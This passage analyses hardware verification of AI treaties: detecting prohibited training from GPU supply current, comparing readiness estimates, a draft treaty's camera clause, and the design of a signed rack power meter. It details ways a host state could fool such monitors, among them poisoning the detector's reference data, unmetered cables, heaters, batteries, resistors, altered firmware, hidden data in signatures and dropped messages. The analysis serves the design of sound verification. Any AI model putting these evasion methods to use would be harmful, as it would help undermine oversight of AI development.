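By late 2026, researchers had tested sensors of this kind on real AI chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around a power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson assumed that the host controlled the software but could not touch the probe, which made the readings authentic, and examined whether they would show what the chip was doing.

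Earlier studies had trained programs on examples of permitted and prohibited work. By Kimpson's account, Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from measurements of electrical current with 97% accuracy, even for types of model their program had not been trained on. Against one form of disguised training, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, though a second test restored it to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using the chips' own reported measurements, but only 43% against one disguise. The host controls the machine that passes on such reports, so a monitor would have to authenticate the reports as well.

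Kimpson's program learned only from recordings of permitted work, in this case inference and idling, and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

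This is a strong result for a small experiment. The model had only 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kimpson did not test a host that adapted its disguise to the detector. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if the same rate applied to each of 10,000 chips, a monitor would face more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

A host could do more damage by tampering with the reference recordings. The program set its alarm threshold using 340 samples of permitted work, or about 28 minutes. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training, or 90 seconds, the threshold rose enough that the program missed every sample from one of the runs in which training shared the chip with inference. The program raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the monitor would have had no warning.

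Inspectors might check the detector by running some undisguised training, but it still caught more than 99% of that, so they would need to test it with disguised training too. Kimpson found that another mistake, leaving idling out of the initial recordings but using it to set the threshold, made the detector miss all 188 hidden episodes. A test with undisguised training exposed that mistake immediately.

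So the monitor has to authenticate the reference as well as the later readings. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an inspector read the code while recording a reference, to confirm that the chips were doing only permitted work. This would make Kimpson's attack much harder, but the host would have to show a foreign inspector some of its most valuable code.

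### Three estimates of readiness

Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Ansari all assessed how close such equipment is to being usable:

| Equipment | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Ansari, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and similar sensors | Suitable sensors still to be designed or identified | High feasibility; 1–2 years in one table, 1–3 in another | Usable now for coarse detection; near-term for recognising AI work |
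| Attestation by chips | Current and next generation unlikely to be robust | Medium; 1–4 years | Needs research and development for treaty use |
| Secure processor sealed in beside the AI chip | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Medium; 2–5 years | Needs research and development |
| Tamper protection | Tamper-proof server enclosures still to be designed | Tamper-evident chips high, tamper-proof chips medium; 1–5 years for both | Should aim for tamper evidence |

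The estimates for power sensors differ partly because they measure different things. Ansari's top rating means that working equipment exists, and data centres do already meter their power, but the meters belong to the operator. Baker and colleagues asked for sensors that could withstand a state determined to cheat. An ordinary electricity meter, like a plant operator's scale, does not meet that standard.

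Scher and Thiergart had low confidence in most of their dates and assumed a political effort comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. No such effort has begun, so the two years that have passed are no reason to expect the sensors to be ready. All three assessments agree that a monitor could not yet rely on chips or sealed processors against a state.

Ansari also wrote that no published study had measured how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training. Seven months later, Kimpson's experiment produced a false alarm count, but only for one chip and its declared work.

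### "Tamper-proof cameras" in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), includes the full text of a possible treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Under Article VII, the parties accept continuous verification of how the chips in these clusters are used. The methods that "may" be used include inspectors, power and network measurements, features in the chips and "tamper-proof cameras".

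The article leaves the choice of methods for making a camera tamper-proof to a technical body that the treaty would create. Any draft has to defer some details, but the 1990 protocol on underground nuclear tests shows how much remains to be written. A camera clause would need equally detailed rules on duplicate sets and examination periods, along with rules about who makes the camera's key and what happens when the picture goes dark.

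The term "tamper-proof" is also too strong. Ansari argued that AI treaties should aim for tamper evidence, as the IAEA does. A treaty that assumes nobody can tamper with a camera might have no procedure for what to do when inspectors find one open.

Elsewhere in the document, Scher and colleagues wrote that current monitoring equipment probably had weaknesses that chip owners could exploit, so inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be switched off. The treaty requires a shutdown whenever the technical body can't get enough assurance by other means.

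Monitoring would be much simpler if the chips were shut down, because a rack that is switched off should draw no power. As with New START's radiation detectors, the expected reading reveals no secrets, though inspectors would still have to test the meter with a known load. The drawback for the host is that a building full of expensive chips would sit idle.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

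Nuclear plants and data centres both have doors, cables and equipment racks that inspectors can seal. Signatures and enclosures would work in much the same way in both. The main differences are what is behind the seals and how often it changes.

AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years. A site with 100,000 chips that replaced them every four years would install 25,000 a year. At eight chips per server, inspectors would have to reseal more than 3,000 servers a year at that site, not counting repairs. That is about an eighth of the number of seals the IAEA verifies worldwide each year. The draft treaty would require 14 days' notice before any transfer of chips and let inspectors watch. This might suit planned replacements but would be awkward when a server fails unexpectedly. Keeping sealed spares at the site would help.

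**Trade secrets** create a problem similar to the one in warhead inspections. Scher and Thiergart expected that in some circumstances, a government might guard its AI code and models as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. The host would therefore want an information barrier between the raw data and the monitor. Baker and colleagues proposed a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that the monitor supplies and operates while the host controls everything that leaves the room. The host could submit its code to this cluster, which would check it and release only a short answer.

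If the host of such a cluster keeps good records, the monitor can also rerun a random part of a declared training run and check whether it gets the same result. Nuclear inspections have no close equivalent, because inspectors can remeasure plutonium but can't repeat its past movements. Small differences between chips can change the results slightly, so the parties would have to agree on how close a match has to be. A successful rerun supports only what the host declared, and wouldn't reveal a second job that the host left out.

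The comparison is weakest for software. New software can change how much AI work a chip does with the same electricity, whereas nothing an operator does with its computers changes the mass of its plutonium. Baker and colleagues reported that the useful share of a chip's theoretical capacity ranges from below 1% to around 90%. A sensor reading that clearly indicated inference in March could therefore fit a mixture of inference and training in June, even if nobody had tampered with the sensor.

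### A signed power meter on one rack

Suppose the parties agree to put a meter on the cable that feeds a rack of 32 H100s. Scher and Thiergart estimated that 100,000 of these chips draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, so the rack would draw about 42 kilowatts at full load. The meter would measure the voltage and current once a second, attach the time and a counter value to each reading, and sign the result. Even with a long post-quantum signature on every reading, it would produce only a few hundred megabytes a day.

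The host could hide power use from the meter by running a second cable to the rack or feeding some of the servers from an unmetered generator. Baker and colleagues wanted inspectors to look for both, and to compare the power readings with the cooling equipment and the heat leaving the building. A host could also move the chips elsewhere and put electric heaters in the rack to keep the reading at 42 kilowatts. The monitor would need a camera or a visit to discover this staged input. A battery between the meter and the servers could smooth out the rapid changes in current that a detector like Kimpson's relies on, while barely affecting the total energy used.

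The host could put a small resistor across the output of a rack's current clamp to make it read 10% low. This would hide about 4 of the rack's 42 kilowatts, enough to run three chips. An inspector could detect this by connecting a heater of known power and checking that the reading rises by the right amount. If the host did the same to many racks, a meter on the hall's main supply would help. A hall with 100 racks should draw 4.2 megawatts, so if every rack meter read 10% low, their total would be 420 kilowatts short. But a 1% error in the hall meter would be 42 kilowatts, enough to hide an entire rack.

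The cable and the digitiser should be in the same sealed box as the clamp, so that the signal travels only a few centimetres before it is signed. The host could still try to alter the program that converts the clamp's signal into kilowatts. Multiplying every result by 0.9 would have the same effect as the resistor. The heater test would reveal a permanent change, but to find a hidden switch, the monitor would need to dismantle some randomly selected meters and compare their programs with a trusted copy.

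The meter could create, certify and erase its signing keys in the same way as Sandia's later electronic seals. But if it sampled the current as quickly as Kimpson's probe, about 200,000 times a second, it might collect information the host wanted to keep secret. Ansari noted that an attacker can learn about protected data by measuring a processor's power use in detail. Reporting only one average a second would reduce this risk, but it would also remove most of the pattern that let Kimpson recognise training.

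The meter could still hide some of that detail in its signatures. The post-quantum schemes that the United States has standardised allow many valid signatures for the same message, so the choice of signature can carry hidden data, a problem Simmons found in the 1970s. Signing a hash of each hour's 3,600 readings, instead of every reading, would cut the number of signatures by a factor of 3,600, but the monitor would then have to wait up to an hour to verify a reading.

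The host could delay or drop messages on the network, though the counter would reveal the gap. Suppose the treaty borrowed a 98% requirement from seismology, which would allow each meter 7.3 silent days a year. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about that time, the level at which their draft treaty requires monitoring of a training run. The rack's 32 chips could perform twice as many. If the host blocked messages from the meters on 100 racks during the same week, the chips could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the draft's limit for any training run. The allowance would therefore be much too generous, unless inspectors came as soon as several meters stopped reporting together.

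The monitor keeps its own copy of the readings, and the meter keeps another until an inspector has compared the two. If the readings must stay in the host's country, inspectors could check the logs there under supervision, as Baker and colleagues suggested. The monitor should at least take home the hourly hashes, which reveal almost nothing about the work but would prevent the host from replacing the log.

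Withholding the sensor readings until the host has made its declaration wouldn't stop it from tailoring the declaration to match them, because the host can put its own meter on the same cable and see almost the same figures. The host should therefore have to declare each job before running it.

Suppose the host declares that all 32 chips will run a chatbot, and the meter shows 42 kilowatts, as expected. The host then improves its software so that 16 chips can serve the same number of users, and secretly uses the other 16 for training. The meter still shows about 42 kilowatts, and every reading is authentic. Measuring rapid changes in current might reveal the training, if the host had agreed to such detailed measurements and the reference was sound. Otherwise, the monitor would have to rerun samples of the chatbot's work on its own trusted computers to find out how many chips the job needed,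 and do this again whenever the host changed its software.
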